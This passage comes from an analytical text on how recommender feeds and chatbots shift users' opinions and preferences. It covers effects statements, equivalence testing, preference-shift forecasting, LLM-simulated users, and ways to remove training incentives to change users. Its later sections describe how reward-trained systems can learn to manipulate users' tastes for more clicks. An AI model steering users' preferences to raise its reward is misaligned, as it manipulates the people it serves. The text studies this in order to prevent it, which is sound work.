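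Search probably works more like the writing experiments, and so does a chatbot when someone asks it how to vote, because in both cases the user chooses the topic. An Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation. Because so few people ask, an average over all users would hide a strong effect on those who do. A company can detect that effect by using its logs to identify conversations on the topic, randomly assigning which version of the system answers them, and surveying those users separately.

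## Stating in advance what effects a system may have on its users

Engineers can make a system's effects on users predictable, in a limited sense, by writing down before release which changes it is allowed to cause and then testing whether it stays within those limits. For example, a company can promise that its feed will not move readers' average view on immigration by more than a stated amount, and then check whether it has kept the promise. This does not let anyone forecast an individual reader's future views.

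### Transparency and purity

In *Software Transparency and Purity* (Communications of the ACM, 2008), the computer security researcher Pascal Meunier proposed two standards for software with hidden functions. Software is transparent if its maker discloses all its functions to users. It is pure if it has no objectionable functions unrelated to its stated purpose. Meunier wanted the second standard because disclosing an unwanted function does not remove it. In 2007, for example, Microsoft's Live OneCare changed users' settings during installation and turned back on services that they had deliberately turned off. Microsoft had documented this, though obscurely, and meant no harm.

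A feed can meet either standard without meeting the other. If its owner openly ranks a favoured candidate's posts higher, the feed is transparent but not pure. A feed that ranks posts only by relevance may be pure even if its code is secret.

Both standards concern functions that somebody built, so a feed that makes people more hostile as a by-product of ranking posts to attract replies could meet both. A stated purpose also doesn't always make clear which effects fall outside it. For example, a news app is meant to inform people, and the information sometimes changes their views on political questions such as taxes.

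### What a routine must leave unchanged

Programmers have a more exact way to rule out unwanted changes, called a frame condition, which specifies what a routine (a named piece of a program) must leave unchanged. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) gives the example of a routine that deposits money in a bank account. Its specification requires the new balance to equal the old balance plus the deposit. A routine that also changed the account holder's name would still meet that requirement, so the programmer adds a clause listing what the routine may modify, in this case only the balance.

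*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) points out that listing the permitted changes takes much less work than listing everything that must stay the same. In *If I'm not pure, at least my functions are*, Meyer proposes a language-wide rule that a routine may change only what its specification mentions. Programmers call a routine "pure" if it changes nothing, which is a stricter meaning than Meunier's.

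People make mistakes in these lists even when they can read all the code. An automatic check of one software library found lists that included properties the routines never changed, and a few changes that the lists omitted.

### From a program's state to a person's opinions

Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure*, a lecture from 2000, gives a formula that helps to show why frame conditions are harder to apply to people:

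what the software does + how the world behaves ⇒ what the customer wanted

A customer wants a lift to come when someone presses a button. The software only switches on a motor, and the lift comes because the motor winds a cable that raises it. With a feed, the customer might want readers not to become more hostile, but the software controls only the order of posts. Whether readers become more hostile depends on how they respond to that order. Jackson calls people "biddable" because a designer can give them instructions but, unlike with a motor, can't count on the response.

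Reading the code therefore cannot establish a frame condition on opinions; that takes an experiment. Because reading almost anything changes people a little, the condition must be weaker, requiring that opinions change by less than a stated amount rather than not at all. A programmer can also require that everything not on a list stay unchanged, whereas a survey covers only the opinions that someone thought to ask about.

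The condition will usually apply to averages, in which opposite effects can cancel out. If a feed moved left-leaning readers 0.3 SD to the left and an equal number of right-leaning readers 0.3 SD to the right, the overall average would not change. The limits therefore have to cover each group as well as the overall average.

### Writing an effects statement

An effects statement is a written list of the effects a system is meant to have on its users, those it may have within limits, and those it must not have. It names a baseline for each effect, someone to measure the effect, and a response to any breach. In *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom*, Herbsleb (2021) urged developers to do much of this by anticipating side effects, measuring whether they appear, and planning remedies in advance. He also thought nobody yet knew much about how to do it well.

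Spotify's rule for deciding whether to release a change is a useful template. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) divides the rule's measurements into four kinds. Success metrics, such as minutes of music played, should improve. Guardrail metrics, such as minutes of podcasts played, must not fall by more than a set tolerance. Deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, must show no statistically significant worsening. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the groups have the intended sizes.

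The first three correspond roughly to intended, tolerated and forbidden effects. But Spotify decides which direction is an improvement for each metric, such as more listening or fewer crashes, and treats only a change in the opposite direction as harm. Opinions on immigration have no agreed better direction, so a limit on how far a system may shift them has to apply in both directions.

The draft below is for an invented news app that ranks articles from publishers its readers follow. A random 5% of new accounts get a chronological feed from the first day and keep it, and these accounts are the baseline. The baseline is fixed because small shifts add up. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, ten versions that each moved opinions 0.04 SD in the same direction would move them 0.4 SD in total without any version breaching the limit.

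| Effect | Baseline | Limit | Who measures | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: readers know more about the week's news | Chronological feed | Significantly higher quiz scores | The company | Revise the ranking within three months |
| Tolerated: readers' average view on ten policy questions shifts | Chronological feed | 0.05 SD in either direction | University survey team | Return to the last version that passed; publish the result |
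| Tolerated: the views of left-leaning or right-leaning readers shift | Same group on the chronological feed | 0.10 SD in either direction, for each group | University survey team | Same |
| Tolerated: affective polarization rises | Chronological feed | 0.05 SD; any fall is allowed | University survey team | Same |
| Forbidden: one party's supporters become less likely to vote | Same party's supporters on the chronological feed | Any significant fall | University survey team | Give everyone the chronological feed that day |
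| Forbidden: staff favour a party or candidate in the ranking | None needed | No such rule | Outside reviewer with access to code and release records | Remove the rule; tell readers |

No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so the draft sets an alarm for the first forbidden effect. The statement should also fix a minimum number of participants, because an alarm based on a tiny survey would rarely go off. The last row bans a staff action, which a reviewer can check without a survey.

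The limits on tolerated shifts are political choices. On a question that splits readers evenly, even a small shift of 0.05 SD would move about 2% of them across the middle and turn a tie into a lead of 52 to 48. A company that thinks this is too much can choose a tighter limit, though that involves a trade-off.

An effects statement sets out which results are acceptable, and a company can write one without knowing which result it will get. Ralph and Oates (2018), in *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering*, doubt that developers can specify much in advance, because the people involved often don't know or agree on what success would be, and complex systems behave in ways that only a prototype reveals. Both points apply to feeds. The company can still set limits and revise them as it learns, provided that it dates each version and does not change a limit after seeing the result to be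 judged against it.

### Proving that an effect is small

A company cannot show that its feed stays within 0.05 SD by finding no significant difference in a trial, because it could get that result on purpose by keeping the trial small. Suppose it compares two groups of 200 people and estimates a shift of 0.02 SD. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.22 SD, so the result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a shift four times the limit.

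An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the shift is at least as large as the limit, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. In practice, the feed passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 SD. The number of people needed, if the true effect is zero, is

people per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ (limit in SD)² = 2 × 8.57 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 6,850

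The 1.645 sets the risk of passing a feed whose true shift is at the limit to 5%. The 1.282 sets the risk of failing a harmless feed to 10% at each end of the range, which leaves an 80% chance of passing. An ordinary trial with an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 SD needs about 6,270 people per group, so this stronger proof needs only about a tenth more people.

If the feed truly shifted opinions by 0.02 SD, which the draft allows, the company would need about 13,700 people per group, rather than 6,850, for the same chance of passing. Halving the limit would quadruple the original 6,850. If asking about opinions before the trial helped as much as it did in the stealth chatbot study, it would reduce the 6,850 to about 1,400.

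An effect can also be statistically significant and still pass. With 100,000 people per group, an estimate of 0.02 SD would be clearly different from zero, but its 90% interval would run only from 0.013 to 0.027 SD.

Sometimes the interval crosses the limit, and the trial is inconclusive. In the stealth chatbot study, for example, the estimated effect was 0.034 SD, but the 90% interval reaches about 0.064, so the study does not show that the effect was below the limit of 0.05. An effects statement has to specify what happens in such a case. The cautious rule is to hold back the release until a larger trial produces a clear result, though this will delay some harmless changes.

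Each added limit gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing it, all ten will pass it less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore give each test more power. The draft has four such tests, because the third row covers two groups of readers. Allowing each test a 5% risk of wrongly failing the change keeps the combined risk within 20%, but raises the requirement to about 10,400 people per group. The left-leaning and right-leaning groups need only about 2,600 each, because their limit is twice as wide.

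The company can keep the 5% threshold for passing, however many limits it adds. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, explains that extra limits cannot make a wrong release more likely when a change has to pass all of them. A feed that breaches one limit is released only if the test for that limit wrongly passes it. Alarms do need a stricter threshold, because a company that checked one alarm every month at 5% would get at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.

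### What companies have promised

Companies have published parts of such a statement, but none of the examples here limits changes in political opinion. The closest to a full statement concerned Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in autumn 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that most users should feel, looking back over six months, that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. He said that if they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would close the service if it could not fix the problem.

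Altman's promise includes an intended effect, a baseline, a threshold and a response if the threshold is not met. But he did not name anyone to measure the result, and a feed could meet his threshold while 49% of its users felt worse off. The test also relies on users imagining life without the app, whereas a trial could compare them with people who did not have it.

In its launch announcement for the Sora app, OpenAI said that it would periodically poll users about their wellbeing (Fortune, 2025) and was not optimising for time spent in the feed. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) adds aims such as favouring creativity over passive scrolling, but attaches no numbers to them. OpenAI closed the app on April 26, 2026. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes the closure to cost, since Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, and does not report whether users felt better off.

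YouTube has published a numerical limit on what people watch, though not on how their opinions change. Its goal is for recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, to produce less than 0.5% of all views. Business Today (2021) quoted a YouTube executive who put the share at under 1% at the time. Elsewhere, YouTube has worded the goal more narrowly, to cover only recommendations from channels the viewer does not subscribe to. YouTube itself defines "borderline" and has stated no consequence for missing the goal.

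For chatbots, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, comes close to a list of forbidden conduct. The October 2025 version bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, emphasising some views over others or refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and has released tests of how well they do. These tests examine the models' answers but do not measure what users believe after reading them.

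The rule also has a large exception for other companies that build products on OpenAI's models. They may instruct the models to take a side, for example against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a road toll might therefore be allowed, unless it broke OpenAI's separate rules against deception.

### The dispute over neutrality

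The draft statement compares everything with a chronological feed, and a critic could ask why that order should be the standard. Brey (1998), in *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, observes that even an alphabetical business directory favours firms whose names begin with early letters. A chronological feed favours people who post often and accounts that an earlier algorithm led the user to follow.

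OpenAI's Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the status quo. Under the Spec, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. Someone has to judge both acceptance and evidence, and the two conflict whenever a popular view has little evidence behind it.

A baseline can be useful as long as other people can reproduce it, even if it isn't neutral, and Brey's examples make it hard to believe that any order is neutral. A company could also use two baselines, such as a chronological feed and a random order of the same articles. A shift that appears against both depends less on the choice of baseline. Some researchers instead try to compute which changes in preference count as "safe shifts". Whatever the baseline, one trial is not enough for every country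 because, as Brey argues, a system's political effects depend on the society around it.

People also disagree about whether a company may aim to change its users at all. YouTube openly aims to in some cases. It accepts that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but still doesn't want to recommend them. Altman leaned toward giving users what they want, writing that if they truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help them.

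Hostility is a harder case than the shape of the Earth because no fact settles how much of it is right. The draft already favors less hostility, since it lets affective polarization fall by any amount but rise by only 0.05 SD. Suppose the company also removes posts containing insults from the feed. If one party's politicians put insults in 20% of their posts and the other's in 10%, the first party loses twice as large a share of its posts. Its supporters could reasonably call this bias, and the company could reasonably answer that the rule is the same for everyone.

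A company can't avoid the problem by declining to choose an aim, because a feed ranked for replies may already be making people more hostile. Publishing an aim and limiting the side effects on users' policy views is more defensible than pursuing the same aim in secret, because it gives critics something to test. The company still has to answer people who have good reason to be angry, and who may suspect that a calmer public mostly suits those in power.

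## Predicting how a new recommender will change its users

A trial can show whether a feed stays within the limits in its effects statement, but only by exposing thousands of people to it. A company with twenty candidate rankings would want to know before running a trial which are likely to breach a limit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from records the company already has.

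The method forecasts preference shifts, which are changes in what a user wants as a result of using a system. A preference for angry political videos differs from an opinion about immigration, though the two may change together. To forecast opinions, a company would also have to link people's choices to their survey answers.

### Learning from past choices

A company's logs record what each user saw and chose, but not what the user wanted. To get from choices to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a user is to pick each item on the screen:

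chance of choosing item x ∝ share of the screen that x takes up × e^(β × x·u)

Here u is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences, and x is a matching list describing the item. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives x·u, the item's value to the user. The number β sets how reliably the user picks the more valuable items; at β = 0, value has no effect on the user's choice.

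A neural network then takes a user's history as input and estimates the user's preferences at the next step. The choice model turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose. This training doesn't require data on the preferences themselves. If people who saw a week of football videos went on to choose more football, the network can predict this only by estimating that their preferences moved towards football.

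A forecast of a new recommender's effect starts from a real user's history. The new recommender fills a screen, and the choice model simulates the user's choice. The software adds both to the history, then estimates the user's preferences again. It repeats this for each step of the forecast, runs the whole simulation many times, and averages the results. Doing the same for every user gives a forecast for the user base.

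Long-standing users may already have changed, like the X users who had followed activists before their algorithm was switched off. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The software can then simulate what would have happened if that user had started with a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

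### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

People's tastes change anyway, so a forecast of change doesn't by itself show that a recommender is harmful. Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. The crudest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. They also use the change that would follow from random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender, although random order isn't neutral.

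The distance between the two paths is

D = sum over all steps t of the average of [xₜ·uₜ(system) − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

- t is the step, such as one screen of recommendations.
- xₜ is the item the user chooses at that step under the new system.
- uₜ(system) is the user's preferences at that step under the new system.
- uₜ(safe) is the preferences the same user would have had at that step under the baseline.

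The average covers the possible choices and preferences, since both are partly random. Each step measures how much more the user values the chosen item than they would have if their preferences had developed under the baseline.

Suppose the item is (1, 0), the user's preferences under the system are (0.9, 0.1), and their preferences under the baseline would have been (0.5, 0.5). The user values the item at 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 under the system, and would have valued it at 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 under the baseline. The distance for this step is 0.4, and five such steps would add up to 2.

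The measure can miss a change in preferences. If the same user had chosen the item (0.5, 0.5), both values would have been 0.5 and the distance zero, although the preferences are just as far apart. An item of (0, 1) would give −0.4 and cancel the first step. A reviewer should therefore look at the forecast preferences as well as the total. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could replace theirs.

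The distance can also serve as a penalty in training. The designer subtracts a share of it from the engagement that the system tries to maximise. With a weight of one third on the distance from each of the two safe shifts, the algebra is simple:

engagement − ⅓ (engagement − value to initial self) − ⅓ (engagement − value to random-baseline self) = ⅓ (engagement + value to initial self + value to random-baseline self)

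The penalised system therefore favours items that would suit the user as they are, as they were, and as they would have been with random recommendations.

### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested all this on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and made users' choices more predictable at two points on it, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards one of the two points. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement, which rewarded it for changing users, drove them to the other point. One trained to maximise only the next step's engagement pushed them in the same direction, but less far.

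The table gives the results when the software had the exact rule for how preferences changed. The totals are as published and differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value to initial self | Value to random-baseline self | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
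| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-term system, the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement fell by almost 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was optimised for that score. The separate columns are more informative, and they show that without the penalty, the long-term system led users to items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

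A company would not know the true rule, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model learned from simulated logs. They trained both long-term systems on this model. It estimated a combined score of 15.15 for the penalised system, whose true score was 15.52, and 7.17 for the unpenalised system, whose true score was 3.36. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but more than doubled the worse one's score. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two designs, but checking a design against a limit, such as 0.05 SD, also requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

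The test was favourable to the method in other ways. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender showed a random mix of items 80% of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of data from the baseline it later had to simulate. Most companies' logs probably contain much less of this data. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences may follow more complicated rules than the simulated ones, for instance because people's beliefs about the world affect what they want.

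### Users who welcome the change

Measuring distance from a baseline penalizes a recommender for every departure, including those its users welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to the method for this reason in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them. Similarly, someone might join a music service hoping to acquire a taste for jazz, and a recommender that helped them do so would score badly if the baseline were random recommendations.

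Ashton and Franklin conclude that designers must learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. These include wishes about how their preferences change. For example, a person may want to develop new interests by exploring but not by being steered. A recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference.

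Carroll and colleagues can reply that they treat a departure from their list of safe shifts as a reason to investigate, not as harm in itself. They say the list is incomplete and accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems. The investigation could include asking users what they think of the change. This reply is good when a person reviews the forecast, but weaker when the penalty is applied automatically in training. In that case, a designer would have to add welcome changes, such as learning to like jazz, to the list of safe shifts.

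Asking users to consent to a change is also difficult, because the recommender must know what an item will do to that particular user, and none of the methods described here can predict that reliably. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a system might change people's meta-preferences and so get their approval for everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. A company could ask new users about their meta-preferences before they see their first recommendation, then check later whether their answers have changed more than those of users on the baseline.

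Political changes are harder to judge than the mushroom example because they also affect people other than the user. A user may be pleased to have become angrier with the other party, but the people they are angry with also have a stake in that change.

### Simulations with simple users

Later simulations show how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase records to simulate shoppers and a recommender that kept learning from them. It concluded that this loop increases the variety of what each person buys. Four months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues called such increases "illusory" in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026).

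The newer study simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm music listening with eight kinds of recommender. It varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. At the end of the music simulation, users who followed recommendations more often had spread their listening more evenly across artists. But the variety of each user's choices fell over the two years, no matter how often users followed recommendations.

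Variety also fell among users who never followed a recommendation, so recommendations cannot explain the whole decline. The assumed choice model may explain part of it, because 40% of the options it offers a user are items that user has already chosen often. Comparing users who follow recommendations with users who don't is a better way to isolate the recommender's effect, and in the music data, those who follow them still show more variety. The dispute is about whether to compare users with their earlier selves or with similar users who had no recommendations.

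Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, based their simulation more closely on real data. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and calibrated it on 40 million posts about the 2024 American election. Among posts linking to sources with a known reputation, low-credibility sources received 22.1% of the simulated exposure, close to their 20.6% of views on X. The simulation predicted that these sources would receive a smaller share if posts could spread widely only when the software rated them likely to draw replies or quotes.

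No users have tried the new ranking, so the close match applies only to the old one. The simulated users never change their habits, and the ranker never retrains, so the forecast for the new ranking covers only the immediate effect. It cannot show whether people would start writing posts to provoke replies.

### Language models standing in for users

A language model can read a post and react to it in the role of, say, a 60-year-old teacher, so a simulation no longer seems to need a formula describing how people choose. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* to study which changes to a feed would get people to engage more with reliable news. They created 13,835 simulated users with realistic ages, genders and levels of education. Each went through 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X and could like,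 repost, comment or follow.

News drew 1.1% of the stand-ins' actions in the unchanged feed. Adding two news posts to each feed raised this to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. Adding two and putting them in the first and third places raised it to 40.8%.

Li and colleagues compared the results for added posts with an earlier experiment on people. The direction of the effect and the gain per extra percentage point of news in the feed both matched, but the raw size of the effect did not. The match is loose, since the earlier experiment measured how much news people watched. There was no human result to compare with the largest effect, which came from moving news to the top. The stand-ins may have over-reacted to the posts' position, since two posts out of forty seem unlikely to take up two fifths of a person's activity.

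Language models have predicted the results of other real trials less accurately. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested them on two trials of COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Some models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Models trained on quantitative data could reproduce the vaccination rates without learning how the campaigns changed them.

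A simulation can look realistic and still be useless for forecasting. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Zonghan Li, 2026) measured the realism and predictive accuracy of the same simulated answers, using an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Models whose answers resembled people's were only slightly better at predicting the treatments' effects. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the predictions worse. The gap between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, so simulated clicks may be especially unreliable.

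*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) gives a reason. Two simulated users who start with the same description can become different people when they are placed in different versions of an experiment. If one gets a feed full of angry posts and the other gets a calm one, the model may infer that the first user was probably angry already, and answer accordingly. The comparison then mixes the effect of the feed with a difference between the users, a problem that random assignment prevents in a real trial. A more capable model will not necessarily fix this, because it may draw such inferences more readily.

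Results can also depend on which language model simulates the users. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), ranking a feed by the simulated users' own votes made their posts more similar in wording with models of both sizes tested, but the finding that the feed suppressed minority views did not hold across models. The paper concludes that "Human-platform claims require human evidence."

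### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers that it was late, and the platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of users for about a week. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the reminders' scores until a user had received one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

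Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Only 18.5% of the group assigned to receive reminders got one, against 2.3% of the other group, so the effect on the people reached must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that their late-night use nearly doubled. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the group assigned to receive reminders. These effects came from changing at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

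Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders revealed that interest, and the recommender changed its recommendations after the campaign. In support, they find that categories popular with celebrity fans gained a larger share of recommendations, while use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

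This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the recommendations without observing how the recommender works internally. It also doesn't quite fit the changes over the following eight weeks, when the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58% while that of games rose by 3.89%. People who stay up later may just watch more of what suits late-night viewing.

The campaign also had the side effect of reducing the share of recommendations devoted to current affairs by about 1.3%, from a base of 0.61% of all videos. The number of current affairs videos people received still rose slightly, because they were watching more of everything. The study did not measure opinions, but it shows that a campaign about sleep can change the share of news in what people see.

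The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it, a discouraging result for predictability. A forecast based on the platform's logs might have done no better. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender misjudged users because it had rarely shown them this material, and a simulator trained on the same logs would have lacked that evidence too. The simulator would also have had to model the recommender's retraining. The live experiment revealed the mistake within a week, but it took two more months to show how long the effect lasted.

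### How forecasts go wrong

A forecast can go wrong from the first step if its choice model is wrong. Suppose a user picks political posts over equally common sports posts 73% of the time. In the formula used by Carroll and colleagues, this means that the difference in value to the user, multiplied by β, is 1, where β measures how consistently the user chooses what they value more. Politics is then worth a full point more than sport if β is 1, but only a quarter of a point more if β is 4. The same clicks could therefore come from a politics enthusiast who chooses erratically or from someone who slightly prefers politics but chooses consistently.

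Carroll and colleagues tried the method with incorrect values of β, and its estimates remained close to the best possible. Larger errors in β made the estimates worse, but they also made the model worse at predicting choices, which a company can check. A different error can come from assuming that people tend to choose what they value. If a person opens a post because it infuriates them, a formula based on this assumption will count the choice as a liking for such posts. On X, the posts people replied to often fitted their values poorly, so this mistake could be common.

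Forecasts also fail when users or circumstances differ from those in the logs. A model trained on adults in an ordinary year may predict poorly for teenagers or during an election campaign. People may also change their behaviour because they suspect an influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which users who know that content affects them can prevent or limit unwanted shifts by consuming less of it. A forecast that assumes passive users would overstate the effect on such people. It is unclear how many real users behave this way, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence.

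Effects that pass from one user to another are missing from any forecast that simulates each person alone. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a social network to the mathematical model so that users influence each other as well. An invented example shows why this matters for a limit. Suppose a feed moves everyone's opinion by 0.04 SD directly, and each person also moves by a quarter of the average shift among their friends. The total shift s must satisfy

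s = 0.04 + 0.25 × s, so s = 0.04 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.053 SD

A forecast for isolated users would put the feed safely below a limit of 0.05 SD, and the feed would breach it.

A forecast that ignores effects between users can match a trial's result and still be wrong, because the trial may understate those effects too. Luo and colleagues point out that their platform's recommender learned from all users together, so the comparison group probably received some of the campaign's effect. They therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

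### Testing the forecaster

A company that has run many experiments can test a simulator on them before trusting it with a new design, which is a much better test than asking whether the simulated users seem human. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes such a test using 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. The simulated users start with only the information available before each experiment began, and the researchers compare the simulated results with the real ones.

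It is also better than checking how well a simulator predicts single actions, although that check can expose a poor simulator. In *AlignUSER* (2026), general-purpose language models and earlier simulators correctly predicted 8% to 24% of users' actions, while versions trained on human behaviour predicted 51% to 53%.

The food experiments measured how many pages people visited. To test forecasts of political opinion in the same way, a company would need past trials in which it had surveyed users, and few companies are likely to have them. Companies could start building a collection by writing down, before each new trial, how much and in which direction they expect each survey group's opinions to change. Until those forecasts have a good record, a company can use them to decide which designs to try first and which groups to watch most closely, but not to skip the trial.

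## Removing a system's incentive to change its users

A company can reject a recommender that is predicted to have bad effects on users, or penalise predicted changes in users during training, but both methods depend on predicting people well. Another approach is to alter the training reward so that a system gets no extra reward for changing its users. Feeds can still change people as a side effect, but training no longer favours recommendations because they do so.

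### How changing a user can pay

Some companies train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the highest total reward. If the reward is clicks over a month, it includes any extra clicks from users whose tastes have changed during that month. Some tastes are easier to serve, because there is more material for them or because people who have them click more. Training can therefore favour recommendations that lead users towards those tastes, even though nobody intended this.

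Suppose an app shows one item in each of ten rounds, on topic A or topic B. The user has a 60% chance of clicking on any B item. Their chance of clicking on an A item is 40% the first three times the app shows one, and 90% after that.

always B = 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 clicks

always A = 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5 clicks

A system trained on total clicks shows A from the start, because the extra clicks in later rounds outweigh those lost in the first three. One trained only on the next click shows B, because a 60% chance of a click is better than 40%. Over five rounds the topics tie at 3.0 clicks, so changing the user increases the total only if training counts at least six rounds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for a simple model in which a user can change only once, and permanently. If the changed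 user brings more reward per round than the unchanged one could, training over enough rounds always creates an incentive to change the user.

The result also depends on whose tastes the training uses to score the clicks.

| What the training counts | Always A | Always B | Topic favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks over ten rounds | 7.5 | 6.0 | A |
| The next click only | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Ten rounds, scored by the user's original tastes | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |
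| Ten rounds, scored by the user's final tastes | 9.0 | 6.0 | A |

Scoring a system by its users' final tastes strengthens its incentive to change those tastes, because a user whose tastes have changed also approves of the rounds that changed them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, since people judge an answer after it has affected them.

The arithmetic is the same whether A is jazz or conspiracy theories, so it shows which change the training favours but not whether that change is bad.

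### Short-sighted training

The simplest remedy is to count only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the incentive to change users as hidden from a system trained this way. Changing users would still raise its later scores, but the training ignores those scores:

A today → click today (counted)

A today → stronger taste for A → clicks later (not counted)

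Researchers found that a routine change to training can bring the incentive back. In their test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so a program trained only on the present round should defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the copies were compared.

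Companies could cause the same problem without using this technique. Suppose a company tries several short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. Each recommender ignores the future, but the company's choice rewards any that gain clicks by changing users during the month. In the ten-round example, a version that happened to favour A would win. Krueger and colleagues did not test selection by a company, but the same reasoning applies.

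Even without selection between copies, a standard algorithm called Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. The algorithm's previous move usually matched its current one, so it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program received the benefit of its cooperation. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

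A system that really is short-sighted can still change its users. If it shows A three times while gathering data, the user comes to prefer A, and the system then keeps showing A because 90% is higher than 60%. The short-sighted recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated in 2022 also shifted its users' preferences.

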